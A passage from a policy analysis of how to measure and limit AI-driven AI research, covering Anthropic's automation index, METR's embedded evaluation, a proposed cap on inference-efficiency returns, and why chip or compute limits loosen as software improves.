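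The efficiency data requested so far is poorly suited to measuring inference. Cunningham and colleagues ask only about training compute, which doesn't change when agents become cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues want inference included, but they count arithmetic operations, which would miss most of OpenAI's kernel work. A better measure would be the chip-hours that a company's best model needs to finish a fixed set of research tasks, on a named chip and at a stated speed. Chan and colleagues consider efficiency figures only low to moderately sensitive, and less so if companies report an industry average. Such figures are therefore easier to request than a breakdown of compute, which they consider highly sensitive.

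Anthropic's index is the most detailed attempt to measure AI's share of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance judged how automated it was. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time and published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't look up the figure for inference work.

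Weighting by staff time could also hide the changes that matter here. Suppose staff spend 10 per cent of their time tuning kernels, then agents take over nearly all of that work and the share falls to 1 per cent. If Anthropic updates its weights to match, the work that AI changed most will barely count in the index. Chan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one remaining human task delays everything else. Automating that task could speed up research enormously but barely change the index.

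Research output per unit of compute is the hardest figure to get. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, but that would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers answered 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 90 per cent, labour and compute would be strong complements, and cheaper agents alone wouldn't help much.

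Outside evaluators can learn more when a company lets them work inside it. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models' scores. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. This estimate is better evidence than a staff survey, but it doesn't separate the effect of cheaper agents from the effect of better ones.

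Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to its own staff's. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and this access would help with that. They recommend confidential reports to governments for the most sensitive numbers. OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

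Tracking alone doesn't settle what to do when a number gets too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its figures would trigger limits.

### The case for restraining efficiency first

Tadepalli proposes a threshold of one for efficiency returns. In his model, the lower of efficiency and capability returns sets the long-run pace, so a government that held efficiency returns at or below one would prevent a software intelligence explosion, however quickly AI learned new tasks. That would take a cut of only about 6 per cent from his baseline of 1.07. Capability returns would have to fall by more than two-thirds from 3.45 before the long-run pace changed. He concludes that regulation to slow frontier AI could prioritise limiting efficiency.

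Even with the cap, efficiency could still rise about 2.4-fold a year if research staff keep growing as fast as they have recently, compared with 2.5-fold at the baseline. But how much the cap slows growth depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth.

| Evidence on efficiency | Annual gain | Efficiency returns | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, with a larger correction for better chips | 2.0-fold | 0.8 | None |
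| Tadepalli's baseline | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | About 6% |
| Inference prices, with the original correction | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 26% |
| Epoch AI's 13-fold price fall, with assumed markups | 6.1-fold | 2.1 | 52% |

In 51 per cent of the model's simulations, there was no intelligence explosion for a cap on efficiency to prevent. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck in research, such a cap restricts the wrong input, and limiting experiments would slow progress more directly.

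Cunningham and colleagues' model also weakens the case for the proposal, because it allows an acceleration without any gains in inference. The cap is guaranteed to prevent one only if Tadepalli is right that efficiency is necessary.

The remaining objections are this writer's own, drawn from Tadepalli's equations and the published figures.

His result concerns the long run, but a government that wants to slow AI today faces a different bottleneck. In the earlier worked example, with half of tasks automated, tripling efficiency raised research output by only 17 per cent, while raising automation to 95 per cent instead raised it about 2.6-fold. While people still do much of the work, limiting capability would slow research more than limiting efficiency.

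A regulator would also struggle to define what the cap covers. Tadepalli counts better work for the same money as efficiency, so a rule about the cost of running models would miss much of what he means. A rule that covered all of it would stop companies from releasing models that program better at the old price, which most people would call a limit on capability. Distillation makes efficiency and capability even harder to separate.

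Efficiency gains are also hard to detect. Chips are made in factories and draw a lot of power, but a new kernel is a file and hardly shows up in list prices. Another problem is that gains come in sudden jumps. A company that found a threefold saving in January would use up about 15 months of its allowance at once and then have to deliberately run its models inefficiently.

Limiting efficiency would make customers pay more for the same work and would hamper safety research. Anthropic's figures suggest that safety research depends more on AI-driven work than other research does. If that work took 20 per cent of all research compute, it would take 40 per cent of safety compute. The figures cover only one week, and Business Today reports that Anthropic considers them conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure of its safety effort. A government could exempt safety teams, but this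 could be difficult because they run the same models on the same software as everyone else.

The most serious weakness of a cap is that companies can buy more chips. Tadepalli's model holds chips fixed, but a company could make up for a year under the baseline cap by giving its agents about 6 per cent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, it grows by 6 per cent in under three weeks.

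I therefore think the proposal is a good reason to measure inference efficiency, but I wouldn't base a law on it. A limit on the chips that run research agents would at least be easier to check.

### Why limits on compute loosen

A limit on chips doesn't stop better software from running more agents on each chip. Suppose a government limits a company to 100,000 chips for research agents, enough to run 30,000 agents at first. The table uses the 3.2-fold annual software gain estimated from inference prices and holds the agents' quality constant.

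| | Agents at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips limited, software improves 3.2-fold a year | 30,000 | 96,000 | 307,000 |
| Chips triple each year, software stays the same | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| Chips triple and software improves | 30,000 | 288,000 | 2.8 million |

Without the limit, the company would have nine times as many agents after two years. But even with it, the number of agents grows about tenfold. To hold the number at 30,000, the government would have to lower the limit to about 31,000 chips after one year and fewer than 10,000 after two.

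A limit on arithmetic operations loosens more slowly, because some improvements get more operations out of a chip without reducing the number needed.

| Improvement | Limit on chips | Limit on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels or fuller batches | Loosens | Little change |
| Lower-precision numbers | Loosens | No change, if all operations count equally |
| Speculative decoding | Loosens, if the chips have spare arithmetic capacity | Tightens slightly, because rejected guesses use operations |
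| A smaller model that does the same work | Loosens | Loosens |

More efficient inference loosens both kinds of limit less for experiments than for running agents, because the only chips it can free for experiments are those that were running models. A limit on total compute could therefore still constrain the development of better models after it no longer constrained the number of agents.

A government could lower the limit each year to match the measured gain in efficiency, but it would need a much better measurement than anyone has published. If software efficiency doubles each year, a limit of 100,000 chips should fall to 25,000 after two years. If it grows 3.2-fold each year, the limit should fall to fewer than 10,000. Companies would also supply most of the data, and they would have an incentive to underreport their progress so they could keep more chips.
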